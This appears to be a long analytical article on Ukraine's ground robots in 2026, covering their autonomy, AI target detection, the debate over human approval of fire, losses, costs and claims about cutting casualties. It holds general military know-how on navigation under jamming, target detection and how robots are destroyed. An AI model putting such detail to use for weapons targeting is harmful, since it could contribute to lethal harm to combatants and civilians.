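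Ground robots have more trouble in buildings, where wheels and tracks struggle with stairs and rubble, and concrete walls can cut the control link just as the robot gets inside. Lava dealt with this in Kupiansk by attacking the building with explosives and thermobaric rockets rather than clearing it room by room. This may be safer for the attackers, but it can kill people who would have surrendered, and it leaves less shelter for the infantry who move in.

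Tunnels are a further problem because infantry on both sides now hides in them, and aerial reconnaissance can miss people. "Thunder", the Khartiia commander, told DW that if the Russians get close to his positions, "we've overlooked something somewhere". An attack may also seem to have killed everyone when some defenders are still below ground.

George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told Asia Times that robots can support frontal assaults but that infantry will always have to occupy and control terrain. He added that mines and FPV drones still threaten the robots. Pavel Shurmei of the Kastus Kalinoŭski Regiment said his unit had tried robots with machine guns but now uses ground robots mainly for supplies.

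Yuliia Trybushna, of the manufacturer NUMO Robotics, gave Asia Times a more hopeful explanation, that combat robots are still uncommon because the army is only now working out how to use them on a large scale. Her company would benefit from wider use, but the variety of methods in these attacks fits her account. In April 2026 the Defence Ministry announced new "drone assault units", which put aerial drones, ground robots and infantry under one system.

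## How much the robots do by themselves

In the attacks without infantry, people steered the robots and, as far as anyone has reported, decided when to fire their guns. But manufacturers advertise many models as using artificial intelligence, which can mean anything from software that draws a box around a figure on the operator's screen to a vehicle that drives itself for hours. Such claims are easier to check when the work is divided into eight functions: steering, following a set route, avoiding obstacles, acting after the control link fails, spotting a person or vehicle, identifying it, keeping the weapon on it, and deciding to fire.

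In April 2026, RAND judged that ground robots were still mostly operated remotely and were autonomous only for specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions. Little had changed by the end of the year. At Ukraine's first Wild UGV competition, in the Lviv region, 20 military teams drove robots by remote control over mud, logs and tyres, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Compete in Challenges Designed to Save Soldiers’ Lives*.

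The table lists the main exceptions. AI KIT is a self-driving module that the manufacturer Tencore fits to its TERMIT robots. Khartiia's Lava regiment tested different software on a supply robot whose model it has not named.

| Function | Who did it in 2026 | Model | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | A person on nearly all robots; software for most of the way in a few trials | Most models; Lava's test robot | Independent observation; unit's account |
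| Following a set route | Usually a person; software alone for 93% of one route | Lava's test robot | Unit's account |
| Avoiding obstacles | Usually a person; software alone on easier ground | Lava's test robot; TERMIT with AI KIT | Unit's account; manufacturer's claim |
| Acting after the link is lost | Most robots stop; software may carry on or turn back | TERMIT with AI KIT | Manufacturer's claim |
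| Spotting a person or vehicle | Software helped the operator | Droid TW 12.7 | Manufacturer's claim |
| Identifying it | Software helped; the operator confirmed | Droid TW 12.7 | Manufacturer's claim |
| Keeping the weapon on it | Software helped | Droid TW | Defence Ministry's description |
| Deciding to fire | A person, with a possible exception for areas marked in advance | Droid TW 12.7; grenade-launcher turrets | Soldiers' accounts |

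There seems to be no published official test of any of these functions.

### Finding the way without satellites

Russian jamming often blocks satellite navigation near the front, so a robot that drives itself has to work out its position from its own sensors. The simplest way is to count wheel turns for distance and use a gyroscope for direction, but the errors add up. If the wheels slip in mud for a tenth of their turns, the robot moves only 900 metres for every kilometre its computer counts. A heading error of one degree puts it about 175 metres off course after ten kilometres.

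Cameras can correct much of this. Software picks out distinctive points in one video frame, such as the corner of a wall, and finds them again in the next. Their shift shows how far the camera has moved and turned. Visual-inertial navigation combines this with readings from gyroscopes and accelerometers. Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, uses it on a bomber drone, according to Militarnyi's *Frontline Robotics Unveils Universal Frodo UGV* (2026). The estimated position still drifts, though more slowly, until the computer can match the camera image to a place on its map.

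Lava made such a map before the mission. A separate system travelled along the route and scanned it with lidar, a sensor that measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. Software used these measurements to build a 3D model of the terrain. On the supply run, the robot used its cameras to detect the road, its edges and any obstacles, and its computer chose how to steer, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). The operator could adjust the route or set the speed for particular sections. It is unclear whether the supply robot also carried lidar.

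A map made this way soon goes out of date at the front, where one shell can put a crater in the middle of the road. Something also has to cross the dangerous ground to scan it before the supplies can go. A unit that has scanned a route will want to use it again, which makes it easier for Russian drone crews to set an ambush, as they did on the river roads into Kostiantynivka.

Tencore told Militarnyi that its AI KIT looks for a passable way forward or for tracks left by other vehicles (*Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat*, 2026). Tracks are a sensible guide because something heavy has already got through, but a drone may have dropped a mine there since.

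### Why off-road driving is hard for software

RAND, comparing the battlefield with Waymo's cars in London, notes that self-driving taxis have difficulty with traffic even on marked roads. A supply robot may have no road to follow, and Noone writes that even machines with the latest vision systems struggle on the churned-up ground between the armies.

Mud is difficult because its depth is hard to judge from the surface. A puddle five centimetres deep can look the same to a camera as one deep enough to trap a wheel, and still water may reflect a laser pulse away from the sensor. An experienced driver can guess the depth from the ruts, but software needs many examples of similar mud, preferably with a record of which vehicles got stuck.

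The software has to distinguish vegetation that will bend from solid obstacles, but tall grass and a low stump can both appear solid. If it treats all grass as an obstacle, the robot will hardly move in summer, and if it ignores grass, the robot will hit the stump. Dense growth also hides the landmarks the robot needs to find its position.

Craters are hard to see from a low vehicle. From ten metres away, a camera 80 centimetres above flat ground shows only the top eight centimetres of the far wall of a crater one metre across, and that strip looks much like a shadow or a small bump. At five metres the camera shows 16 centimetres, but a robot moving at 8 km/h will reach the edge in just over two seconds.

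Debris comes in too many forms for software to recognise every object. AI KIT partly avoids this problem by judging an obstacle's size and nature without identifying it exactly, so it can treat both a fallen tree and a wrecked car as things that block the way. It uses a thermal camera at night and in bad weather. A preset procedure then determines whether the robot can continue and what it should do if it can't. This approach should work for large objects, but it may miss a loose cable, which can also stop a robot, because cables are thin, dark and often half buried.

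Autonomy takes a lot of computing power. RAND points out that a computer on board makes the robot more expensive and complex, while a computer elsewhere needs the same vulnerable link that autonomy is supposed to replace. Noone writes that sensors are getting cheaper, but units often lose a robot and all its sensors after a few trips.

### The trials of 2026

Lava's trial has the clearest figures. In October 2026 the regiment sent a robot along a 20-kilometre supply route in the Kharkiv sector. Software drove 93% of the way, and an operator steered for the other 1.4 kilometres. 24 Канал reports that the operator intervened only once. Dense vegetation made this necessary, according to InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026). The software came from the German company Apex.AI, and the Ukrainian-Estonian company Farsight Vision also supplied technology.

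Nobody has published the robot's speed. At 8 km/h, the speed of the Tarhan on Khartiia's winter supply run, the trip would have taken two and a half hours, and the operator would have steered for about ten minutes of it. The crew could watch for mines and drones the rest of the time, as Mukhina writes.

Andrii Kopach ("Mathematician"), who commands Lava's ground-robot battalion, gave a much lower figure for ordinary work. According to InternetUA's summary of his interview with Радіо Свобода, difficult terrain and barriers currently limit the software to an average of 20 to 30% of typical routes. This could mean that it can drive about a quarter of the way on a typical route, or complete about a quarter of such routes. Either way, the October route was unusually suitable. Kopach has good reason to promote the project, so his lower figure deserves more weight than the 93%.

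Tencore told Militarnyi that its module was in combat two months earlier, in late August, when the 429th Achilles Brigade used TERMIT robots with AI KIT on a 17-hour mission. The company has not published the distance, how much of the way the software drove or how often an operator stepped in. Driving for 17 hours at 8 km/h would cover 136 kilometres, far more than the 40 to 50 kilometres similar cargo robots can cover on one charge, so the robots probably stood still for much of the time. AI KIT keeps working while a robot is stationary, and the robot uses little power in standby.

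24 Канал called Lava's trip the world's first combat supply mission with AI at the controls, and Tencore now says the same of the August operation. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, notes that Tencore was less certain in November, when it called its first combat mission only "maybe" the world's first and did not name the unit. If the August date is right, Tencore's trip came first, but Lava has given much better evidence that software did most of the driving.

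Self-driving robots are still very rare. By November Tencore had delivered just over 20 of its autonomy kits to combat units and had scheduled another 210, according to Militarnyi's *TENCORE's Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026). Those 210 would equip about 1% of the more than 22,000 robots the Defence Ministry had under contract by July.

The 30% in that headline comes from Maksym Vasylchenko, Tencore's chief executive, who was passing on a regiment commander's statistics. The commander reportedly found that AI KIT had helped save more than 30% of the unit's "assets". The figure is hard to interpret without the number of robots or the losses before the module arrived. If each of the roughly 20 kits went on one robot, 30% would be about six robots across all the units that had them.

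### After the link drops

Vasylchenko told Militarnyi that soldiers used AI KIT mainly to keep a robot moving when it loses its link. Nobody can predict where on the route the link will fail, so the crew programs instructions beforehand, and the module follows them when it detects that the signal has gone. InternetUA's *Українська Tencore створила екосистему наземних дронів і представила модуль автономного керування* (2026) describes two options: continuing along the route or returning to base.

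That account fits poorly with what Tencore told Militarnyi three weeks later, in December. The company said it was still working on robots that could keep moving without operator input, communications or GPS, and that most of the missions customers had asked about required this missing capability. Perhaps the current module can keep the robot moving when the link is lost but GPS still works, or for a short distance when both are lost. Until Tencore explains the difference, its claim that the robot can carry on under "complete" jamming is best read as a goal.

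A supply robot that continues without its operator's control may reach soldiers who need ammunition, but it may also drive into an ambush that the operator would have seen from a drone. If it is carrying a wounded person, turning back could take them to the position they had just left. The crew has to decide whether it should continue or turn back before it sets out, when they know least about what will happen.

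A person usually has to unload the robot at the end of the route. The TERMIT has modules that can tip out its cargo automatically, but Tencore said nobody had asked for a robot that could do this when its control link is down.

### DevDroid's target detection

Software has gone further in helping operators find targets. DevDroid's chief executive, Yurii Poritskyi, said in an interview published on 8 January 2026 that the company had added a three-camera system (Litnarovych, *No Hiding for Russian Troops as Ukrainian Ground Drones Gain AI Vision*). The daytime camera can detect people at up to 1,000 metres, and the thermal camera at 600 to 700 metres, depending on the weather. The wide-angle camera shows what is in front of the robot and which way people are moving (Militarnyi, *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms*).

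One camera isn't enough. If the daytime camera's picture is 1,080 pixels high and covers five degrees from top to bottom, a man 1.7 metres tall standing a kilometre away is about 21 pixels high. The camera can find him, but only if it points in the right direction. In a wide-angle picture that is also 1,080 pixels high but covers 60 degrees, he is less than two pixels high and easy to miss.

The software has two modes, according to TechUkraine's *Battlefield Evolution*. One alerts the operator to any change in the picture, which could be a soldier, a dog or a branch moving in the wind. The other looks specifically for people. DevDroid trained the software on real combat footage to reduce false alarms, and NextGen Defense reports that this helps it tell enemy soldiers and equipment from other objects. No figures seem to be available for how often it raises a false alarm or misses someone.

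After an alert, the operator takes over to identify the person and decide whether to shoot. In April 2025 the Defence Ministry said that, with additional equipment, the Droid TW could autonomously detect and recognise targets and follow them as they moved, but that an operator engaged them remotely with a tablet or gamepad, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Ministry unveils AI-powered Droid TW combat robot* (2025). The lighter Droid TW 7.62 also has some automatic target detection, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Droid TW 7.62 UGV Helps Repel Russian Assault*.

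The ministry's page on the Droid TW gives longer ranges than Poritskyi does, at 1.5 kilometres by day and one kilometre at night. Those figures may be for spotting vehicles, which are bigger and hotter than people, or for what an operator can notice without software. The gun can hit targets up to a kilometre away, according to the same page, so at night the robot can shoot further than its software can reliably spot a person.

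### Who decides to fire

Nearly all the evidence indicates that a person controls the robots. This includes the accounts of the 45-day defence and of "Afghan", the officer from the 33rd Mechanised Brigade.

The clearest possible exception is the grenade-launcher turret that Zinkevych of NC13 described, which fires across an area its operator has marked in advance. If nobody approves each burst, the software determines when the turret fires within that area. It would then work rather like a minefield, although an operator with a working link could switch it off.

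In June 2026 the Third Army Corps presented a robotic system that can detect, track and engage aerial targets autonomously, according to Asia Times. A representative of Brave1 said that robots with AI were already at the front on missions from fire support to air defence, including against Shahed attack drones. Neither statement shows that a robot has fired at people without approval. In fire support, the AI could be doing no more than giving alerts like DevDroid's. Air defence differs from firing at people because an attack drone may be in range for only a few seconds, which leaves a person less time to decide, and has nobody aboard, so there is less harm if the software picks the wrong drone. The gun still has to avoid hitting Ukrainian aircraft and anyone underneath.

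### Aerial drones that finish the attack themselves

Software does more of this work on flying drones. On many attack drones, the pilot finds a target and locks the software onto it. The software then keeps the target in the middle of the picture and steers towards it, even if jamming cuts the link on the way down. Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, reports that Ukraine already uses AI to fly drones at targets, among other jobs, but that pilots still fly most drones.

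Some systems now appear to find targets themselves, as well as finish attacks the pilot began. An October 2026 report by Радіо Свобода, headlined "Found it, hit it. Without an operator now" in Ukrainian, quotes praise for software that marks a target a kilometre away even when the pilot can't see it. This is a much bigger step than following a target the pilot picked, because the pilot may no longer have chosen who or what the drone attacks.

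The last 500 metres to a target are harder for a ground robot than for an aerial drone. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers them in 18 seconds, usually with nothing in the way and the target in view. A one-way attack robot moving at 8 km/h needs nearly four minutes. It has to get round holes and rubble, and its camera may lose the target each time the robot dips into a rut. It could use software similar to the drone's for the last few metres, but there seems to be no public account of one that has.

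### Lost links and too few operators

Unreliable connections create most of the demand for autonomy. A robot that can drive itself past a jammer or through a dip in the ground doesn't need a perfect connection, and Lava hopes to depend less on Starlink. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute expects the Ukrainians to be working hard on full autonomy, and told Noone that "they'll probably crack the problem at scale."

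The other reason is the shortage of people. RAND notes that remote operation does not greatly reduce how many people an army needs, because each robot still has an operator. Kopach wants each operator to supervise several robots and step in only when necessary, rather than drive one.

How many robots a dispatcher could handle depends on how often they need help. If software drives 93% of the way, as in October, each robot needs a person 7% of the time. If five robots need help at random times, two or more would need it at once about 4% of the time, which one operator might manage. If software can drive only a quarter of a typical route, each robot needs a person 75% of the time. Even with only two robots, both would need steering at once 56% of the time, and one would have to wait in the kill zone. For now, software is more likely to let tired drivers rest than to replace them.

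### Keeping a person in the decision to fire

Lost links are also an argument for automating guns, because software that could fire by itself would keep a gun working under jamming. It could also react faster than a human operator and wouldn't need sleep.

But a firing mistake can kill someone who is not fighting, whereas a driving mistake usually means losing a robot. Civilians still live between the armies. A figure moving slowly along a road near Lyman could be a Russian infiltrator or just as easily someone like Antonina Horuzha, the 77-year-old whom a robot evacuated. In the 21-pixel image of a man a kilometre away, a rifle barrel is less than a pixel thick and a coloured armband is about one pixel wide. A closer view or a stronger zoom would help, but people also judge from context. An operator may know that a family refused to leave a certain house, or that a Ukrainian patrol is late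 coming back.

Someone crawling towards a position may be attacking it, or may be wounded and unable to stand. Some of Ukraine's own wounded have crawled for days to reach safety, and software that has learned to recognise people moving low to the ground as infantry could fire on them.

Russian soldiers also surrender to these machines. The first did so in 2025, and three more surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman in January 2026, according to the Lowy Institute. A surrender is especially hard to judge in smoke, or when one man in a group raises his hands and the others keep shooting. If a robot is firing without a link to its operator, nobody can order it to stop.

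The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Ukraine, forbids attacks on civilians not taking part in hostilities, people who have surrendered and people too badly wounded to fight. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, an attacker must treat them as one. Software can score how closely a figure resembles a soldier, but someone still has to decide how much doubt should rule out an attack.

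Responsibility is also easier to trace when a person fires. If an operator shoots a man with his hands up, investigators can find out what was on the screen and who gave the order. If software fires, perhaps nobody saw the man. War-crimes prosecutors generally have to prove intent or knowledge, and an engineer whose program mistook a farmer for a soldier had neither. The commander who sent the robot is responsible for where and when he used it, but could plausibly say that nobody expected the mistake.

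A human operator can still make a bad decision. Remote crews work with delayed, grainy video and sometimes very little sleep, and people who see a long run of correct alerts tend to stop checking them. An operator who has two seconds to press "yes" can be held responsible afterward but adds little else. Keeping a person in the decision protects people only if the operator has a clear enough picture and enough time to say no.

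### What Ukrainian officials have said

Ukraine seems to have published no rule on who must approve a shot from a ground robot. The closest thing to a policy is officials' descriptions of what they are building. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence Ministry's AI centre, told Reuters in June 2026 that the aim was a single system to recommend decisions at every level from front-line units to strategic command. Hunder writes that these recommendations would go to human commanders. Tsvok was talking about planning and command, so his remarks don't settle what happens when a robot's camera detects a soldier.

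The ministry says the Droid TW's software finds and follows a target, and a person engages the target by remote control. That description covers only one robot as it was in 2025 and sets no limit on later models. Ihor Shmyryov of Brave1 told Asia Times that robots can patrol and hold positions, but he did not discuss who would approve their fire.

Other official aims favour more automation. Tsvok predicted a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years, in which the side with more data and a better understanding of it would have the advantage. He also said AI would speed up planning and carrying out a strike. A faster process leaves a commander less time to question a recommendation.

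### More autonomous robots

Lava's next step is to use self-driving robots for evacuation. Software that could keep a robot moving after it loses its link would help greatly on these trips, because a patient who can't walk has no other way out. Evacuations also leave less room for error than supply runs. The regiment plans to try similar systems from Ukrainian companies and eventually to have one operator control a group of supply and combat robots together.

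Frontline Robotics has agreed to develop AI-based threat detection with Dropla, a Danish-Ukrainian company, and to put its Burya turret on Dropla's Logist robot. Militarnyi reports that Frontline's own six-wheeled robot, the Frodo, is already available to the armed forces and can carry a Burya with a machine gun or grenade launcher, but an operator controls the weapon remotely.

The military has also launched a competition for new designs. Its stated aim is to "maximise the automation of the front lines" and reduce the risk to soldiers. The announcement included an AI-generated picture of humanoid robots firing at human-shaped targets. But according to Noone, the army considers humanoids heavy, expensive and liable to fall over, and Tollast doesn't expect to see them at the front soon.

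Tollast thinks four-legged robots are much more likely. They could step over rubble and trenches that stop wheeled robots, but their software would have to plan each step as well as the route. He also mentions uncrewed tanks. Khartiia's engineers have already converted an American M113 armoured personnel carrier to clear mines and carry supplies without a crew, but its cameras still send live video to an operator.

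## Losses, upkeep and the soldiers still needed

Self-driving software can help a robot that has lost its control link, but it does little against drones and mines, which now destroy ground robots much faster than before. In August 2026 a robot commander in Khartiia said that robots which once lasted 12 to 15 missions near Kupiansk were lasting three or four, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*. He said the army needed "Arabian steeds", presumably meaning lighter and faster robots.

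### What destroys the robots

Russian drones account for most of Ukraine's ground robot losses, Rivero writes for the Modern War Institute. "Scrooge", a commander on the Kupiansk front, told DW that the Russians "hunt" the robots. Drone crews can spot a robot by its shape or heat, and a mine can stop it on an open road, where a drone destroys it. Armour gives some protection, but Bidochko points out that it also adds weight, heat and cost. Ukraine has mostly chosen lighter robots that it can replace quickly.

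Crews sometimes make their robots easier for the Russians to hit by reusing routes. Andrei Kushniarou, who commands the "Da Vinci Wolves" battalion, has seen operators take supplies along the same route for half a year, according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*.

Mud, flat batteries, broken parts and lost links cause other losses, though nobody seems to have published figures for each cause. A stranded robot may still work, so crews are tempted to fetch it. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* reports that soldiers in one battery of the 33rd Mechanised Brigade walk several kilometres under the threat of FPV drones to recover robots, which exposes them to the danger the robots were meant to spare them.

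### How many trips a robot makes

Few units say how long their robots last. 112.ua's *Robots on the Frontline* gives an average of four missions before a robot is destroyed or disabled. The article is about the 60th Brigade near Lyman, but it is unclear whether the average is the brigade's own. The Kyiv Post's *Inside a Secret Workshop Near Kharkiv, Ukrainian Soldiers Build Robots* reports that some of Khartiia's robots last for dozens of runs and others never return from their first.

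| Unit | Model | Missions before loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khartiia, near Kupiansk, earlier | Not given | 12–15 | Mukhina |
| Khartiia, near Kupiansk, August 2026 | Not given | 3–4 | Mukhina |
| Possibly the 60th Brigade, near Lyman | Not given | 4 on average | 112.ua |
| Khartiia, near Kharkiv | Built in its own workshop | From 1 to dozens | Kyiv Post |
| Unnamed unit | TERMIT | At least 18, all in one month | Lowy Institute |

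Maksym Vasylchenko of the manufacturer Tencore said in late 2025 that one brigade had reported losing two to five robots a day, according to Bidochko. That would be 60 to 150 a month, when the whole army was recording just over 2,900 missions a month. Either this brigade used robots exceptionally heavily or it lost that many only on bad days.

Four missions can hardly be the average lifespan of a robot across the whole army. At that rate, the 171,253 missions from January to October 2026 would have used up about 43,000 robots, nearly twice the number the ministry had under contract by July. Units also buy robots themselves, but probably not enough to make up the difference. The shortest lifespans probably come from the most dangerous sectors.

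### What a delivery costs

A robot's lifespan largely determines the cost of what it delivers. Suppose the chance of losing it on any one trip is *p*. It completes at least one trip with probability 1 − *p*, at least two with probability (1 − *p*)², and so on. Adding these up gives the average number of completed trips:

(1 − *p*) / *p*

A hypothetical robot that costs $15,000, carries 200 kilograms and has a one-in-ten chance of being lost on each trip would complete nine trips on average, delivering 1.8 tonnes at about $8,300 a tonne. Individual robots' lifespans would vary widely with luck. One in ten would be lost on its first trip, while about one in eight would complete at least 20, which fits the spread that Khartiia's soldiers described.

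Khartiia's own figures allow a more realistic estimate. In April 2026, *Are Robots Replacing Soldiers in Ukraine War?* (Zakharchenko, 2026) put the price of a robot at 300,000 hryvnias, or up to $7,000, including its control system. An operator known as "Gurni" told Zakharchenko that his battalion had delivered over 25 tonnes in more than 80 missions, or about 310 kilograms a trip. The last row of the table combines 112.ua's average with the $30,000 that, according to CEPA, DevDroid charges for a robot without a gun.

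| Case | Price | Load | Trips before loss | Delivered | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative, *p* = 0.1 | $15,000 | 200 kg | 9 | 1.8 t | $8,300 |
| Khartiia, earlier lifespan | $7,000 | 310 kg | 12–15 | 3.7–4.7 t | $1,500–1,900 |
| Khartiia, August 2026 lifespan | $7,000 | 310 kg | 3–4 | 0.9–1.2 t | $5,600–7,500 |
| DevDroid's price, 112.ua's lifespan | $30,000 | 200 kg (assumed) | 4 | 0.8 t | $37,500 |

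The shorter lifespan roughly quadruples Khartiia's cost per tonne. It corresponds to a 20 to 25% chance of losing the robot on each trip, up from 6 to 8%. Gurni's battalion ran its 80 missions in about two-thirds of a month. It would have lost about six robots on those missions at the earlier, longer lifespan and about 23 at the shorter one.

These are rough estimates. A load of 310 kilograms is more than a TERMIT can carry, so the battalion may use bigger robots or include some cargo brought back in its figures. With 200-kilogram loads, each tonne would cost over 50% more. But a robot destroyed on its way home has already delivered its cargo. If every loss happened on the return journey, each robot would make one more delivery than the formula gives, which adds little for a robot that lasts 15 trips but a lot for one that lasts three.

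The table also leaves out repairs, spare batteries, satellite service, aerial drones and the crew's time, as well as the soldiers who would otherwise have carried the load. Gurni said of a robot, "If it is destroyed, you lose equipment," and called the death of two or three soldiers a much greater loss.

### The work behind each robot

When a drone destroys a robot, the operator survives, as RAND points out, and can drive another the next night. But each robot also needs people besides its operator.

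Robots can save labour on supply runs as well as move it to safer ground. If a position is ten kilometres from the last place a pick-up can reach, ten soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each would need about five hours to walk there and back, or 50 hours of work in total. A robot carrying the same 200 kilograms at 8 km/h would make the round trip in two and a half hours. This would require seven and a half hours of work from a driver, a navigator and a drone pilot, and another five from two soldiers at the launch site. Even if two mechanics then each spent eight hours working on the robot, the total would be under 30 hours. This example ignores training and failed trips. Where the road is still usable, a robot saves no labour compared with a pick-up.

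Brigades put engineering workshops of ten to twelve people inside their unmanned systems battalions, according to Rivero. The engineers adapt new robots to local conditions, make spare parts and change radio frequencies when Russian jamming changes. Mud and rough ground quickly wear out tracks and motors, and a workshop near the front can return a robot to service within hours. The Lithuanian Riflemen's Union has developed a mobile workshop for about $36,000. It has two technicians, a 3D printer and welding equipment, and can work for two days without resupply.

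Spare batteries are hard to get. Olexiy Severyn, whose company makes the Ravlyk, told Euromaidan Press that units beg him to include a second battery with each robot. Buying one separately requires several layers of military permission and is "harder than to buy a new UGV", he said. His company replaces wheels at its own expense so that a repair takes a week instead of a month. "Electric", the drone expert in the 93rd Brigade, called access to spare parts "critical" and said the brigade supplies them from its own resources.

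Training a ground-robot operator can take a few months, and not every brigade can spare soldiers from the front for that long, according to The Strategist's *Better to use (and lose) robots than soldiers* (2026). One of the 33rd Brigade's operators, "Sid", is 54 and was already driving a robot after six months in the army. Severyn said ground-robot operators have no simulators like those for FPV pilots. Experienced instructors are scarce because they are also needed at the front, and what they teach goes out of date in about six months.

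The first school for ground-robot operators opened in November 2024, and by mid-2026 the Defence Ministry had certified seven private ones, Bidochko writes. The number of units using ground robots nearly doubled between January and May 2026, from 117 to 230. In June Kushniarou said most brigades still had no working specialist unit. Almost every brigade had one by November, so many of the crews must be new to the job.

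### Too many models

Ihor Shmyryov of Brave1 counts about 270 Ukrainian manufacturers and 550 models, though Yuliia Trybushna of NUMO Robotics told The Strategist that only 20 to 25 companies produce at scale. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that closer to 200 models were in circulation, and the state's online marketplace offered about 33. The count of 550 probably includes many prototypes, but even 33 models are a lot for a repair system to support.

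Ground robot models "have different parts, different nuts and bolts, different motors," said Ivan Halenko, a Ukrainian officer. Mechanics often can't reuse a motor or power connector from a wreck on another model. Mykyta Puz of the Azov Corps said units have to modify "basically every one" before they can use it. Starlink terminals don't come as standard, and many robots arrive without night-vision or thermal cameras. Some foreign models have been worse, including one whose safety cut-off switch could be triggered by the jolting of an ordinary drive.

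A unit that relies on one or two manufacturers can run out of robots if a Russian missile hits a factory or parts fail to arrive from China, Kushniarou said. Buying from many manufacturers spreads this risk but requires far more kinds of spare parts, and mechanics who understand a dozen systems.

As a compromise, the 93rd Brigade uses no more than ten models and relies on two of them for most of the work. It has also designed a universal control board and is installing it in all of them. This standardises the electronics, but the wheels and motors still differ. The Defence Ministry has promised a centre that will be manufacturers' single point of contact with the military, and the ministry's August tender set common specifications for new robots.

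Bidochko is more positive, writing that common standards let more than 200 manufacturers supply "what increasingly functions as a single fleet". This describes mission planning fairly, because units can manage any model in Delta, but Halenko's account suggests that it isn't yet true of repairs.

### The 30% cut in casualties

The claim that robots have cut Ukrainian casualties by up to 30% began as the result of a simulation run by the Central Research Institute of the Armed Forces. Charter 97's *The Ukrainian forces are using robotized military equipment at the front* (October 2024) cited a report by NV, whose source was an unnamed person in the General Staff.

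Charter 97's article gives inconsistent figures for the result. It says in one place that losses fell "by almost a third", in another that they fell "to 30%" (a cut of 70%), and in a headline that they fell almost threefold. It also says that combat confirmed the finding, but gives no casualty figures.

Later versions also differ in how certain they sound. In 112.ua's *Let robots perish, not people*, Vitalii Dobrianskyi, the armed forces' head of innovation, said only that robots "can help" to reduce losses by 30%. Rivero wrote that, according to the General Staff, they "have reduced" casualties by up to 30%, and Euromaidan Press repeated the claim as an achievement in June 2026. Bidochko is the most careful, describing a 2024 model of what systematic use of robots could do in the units they support.

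Ukraine also had too few robots in 2024 for them to cause such a large drop in casualties across the whole army. Its manufacturers delivered about 2,000 that year, by Rivero's count, and the government did not pay for its first ones until November, after the claim had appeared. A few well-equipped units may have seen a large drop. Showing that robots caused it would require comparing those units with similar ones that had no robots, and no such comparison seems to have been published.

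There is better evidence that robots have taken over particular dangerous jobs. According to Bidochko, the 3rd Assault Brigade says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and dead. That must have kept many stretcher-bearers out of danger.

### The plan to replace a third of the infantry

The other 30% figure comes from Andrii Biletskyi, commander of the Third Army Corps. He told the Ukrainian news programme TSN, in an interview that Low reposted in translation in March 2026, that the army could take up to 30% of infantrymen off the line of contact that year, and up to 80% in the near future, if it pursued technological innovation. His forecast was about who has to be at the front, and the soldiers taken off the line could still be needed further back.

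A blunter version was circulating by 21 March. UNITED24 Media's *Ground robots could replace one third of troops* quotes him as saying, "We will replace a third of soldiers with robots." In May his adviser Vladyslav Sobolevskyi told a forum in Odesa that the corps planned to replace about 30% of its infantry by the end of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *From drones augmenting infantry to drones replacing it*. Sobolevskyi also said in the speech that 30% of the corps's drones take part in attacks, which is a separate figure.

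In June, the corps's deputy commander, Maksym Zhorin, set an earlier deadline of autumn for replacing 30% of its front-line soldiers with robots, according to 24 Канал's *НРК до осени мають замінити 30% людей на фронті* (2026). By September the aim was again the end of the year, and The Jerusalem Post wrote that the corps "wants to" replace around a third.

The corps has probably not reached its target of a third, and as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have announced that it has. Battalion commander Andrii Kupriianov's 80% estimate, reported by EconoTimes, was for logistics, and at the end of November soldiers were still telling Ukrinform what robots could take over from the infantry.

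Outsiders could not check such an announcement, because the corps hasn't published how many infantrymen it has or what it means by "replace". 24 Канал reports that the corps's brigades are also short of people. A robot that does the work of an unfilled post is useful, but it doesn't release a soldier from the front.

The soldiers who use the robots make more modest claims. "Technology can be deceived," said Gurni, who does not expect machines to fight without infantry until the distant future. Robots may also create more digging for the infantry. Tonya Levchuk of the Liberty Ukraine Foundation told the Lowy Institute that trenches would have to be wider, smoother and better covered for robots to move through them.

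### Russia's robots

Russia uses ground robots for the same jobs. In *Російські наземні роботизовані комплекси (НРК) у війні Росії проти України*, published in April 2026, the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch identified 32 Russian models and reported that at least 20 had appeared in combat. Before the full-scale invasion, Russia concentrated on large, expensive machines such as the Uran-9, which lost contact with its operator 19 times during trials in Syria. StateWatch found no sign of it at the front in Ukraine.

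The most common Russian model is now the Kurier, a tracked robot that carries up to 200 kilograms. Its chassis costs about $11,000 and can take a machine gun, a grenade launcher or a rack of mines. Other models carry FPV drones to a launch site. Nearly all are remotely controlled. Internal Russian military documents report clogged tracks, weak batteries, poor thermal cameras and parts that fail, leaving robots idle. Like Ukrainian robots, they may last only a few trips.

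StateWatch describes at least 20 Russian manufacturers and a shift from state factories to private companies, often with help from pro-government volunteer groups. That doesn't support Shmyryov's claim to The Strategist that Russia picks one or two designs and puts state money behind them. Russia may have a smaller version of Ukraine's compatibility problem. It also depends heavily on China for motors, batteries and cameras.

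In January 2026 Major Olha Meloshyna, spokesperson for Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said Ukrainian troops still detected Russian ground robots relatively rarely but that Russia could quickly produce more (ArmyInform, *Destroying individual enemy ground robotic systems is critically important*, 2026). Ukraine has since reported a steep rise in the number of Russian ground robots it hits.

| Date, 2026 | Count | What it covers | Source |
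|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May | 1,294 | Destroyed, General Staff | Romanenko (2026), *Ukrainian forces have destroyed 1,294 Russian ground robotic systems* |
| 17 September | Over 3,000 | Struck by drones since January | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) |
| 23 November | 3,213 | General Staff's total since 2022 | Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* |
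| 24 November | Over 4,000 | Hit since January | Vivdych |

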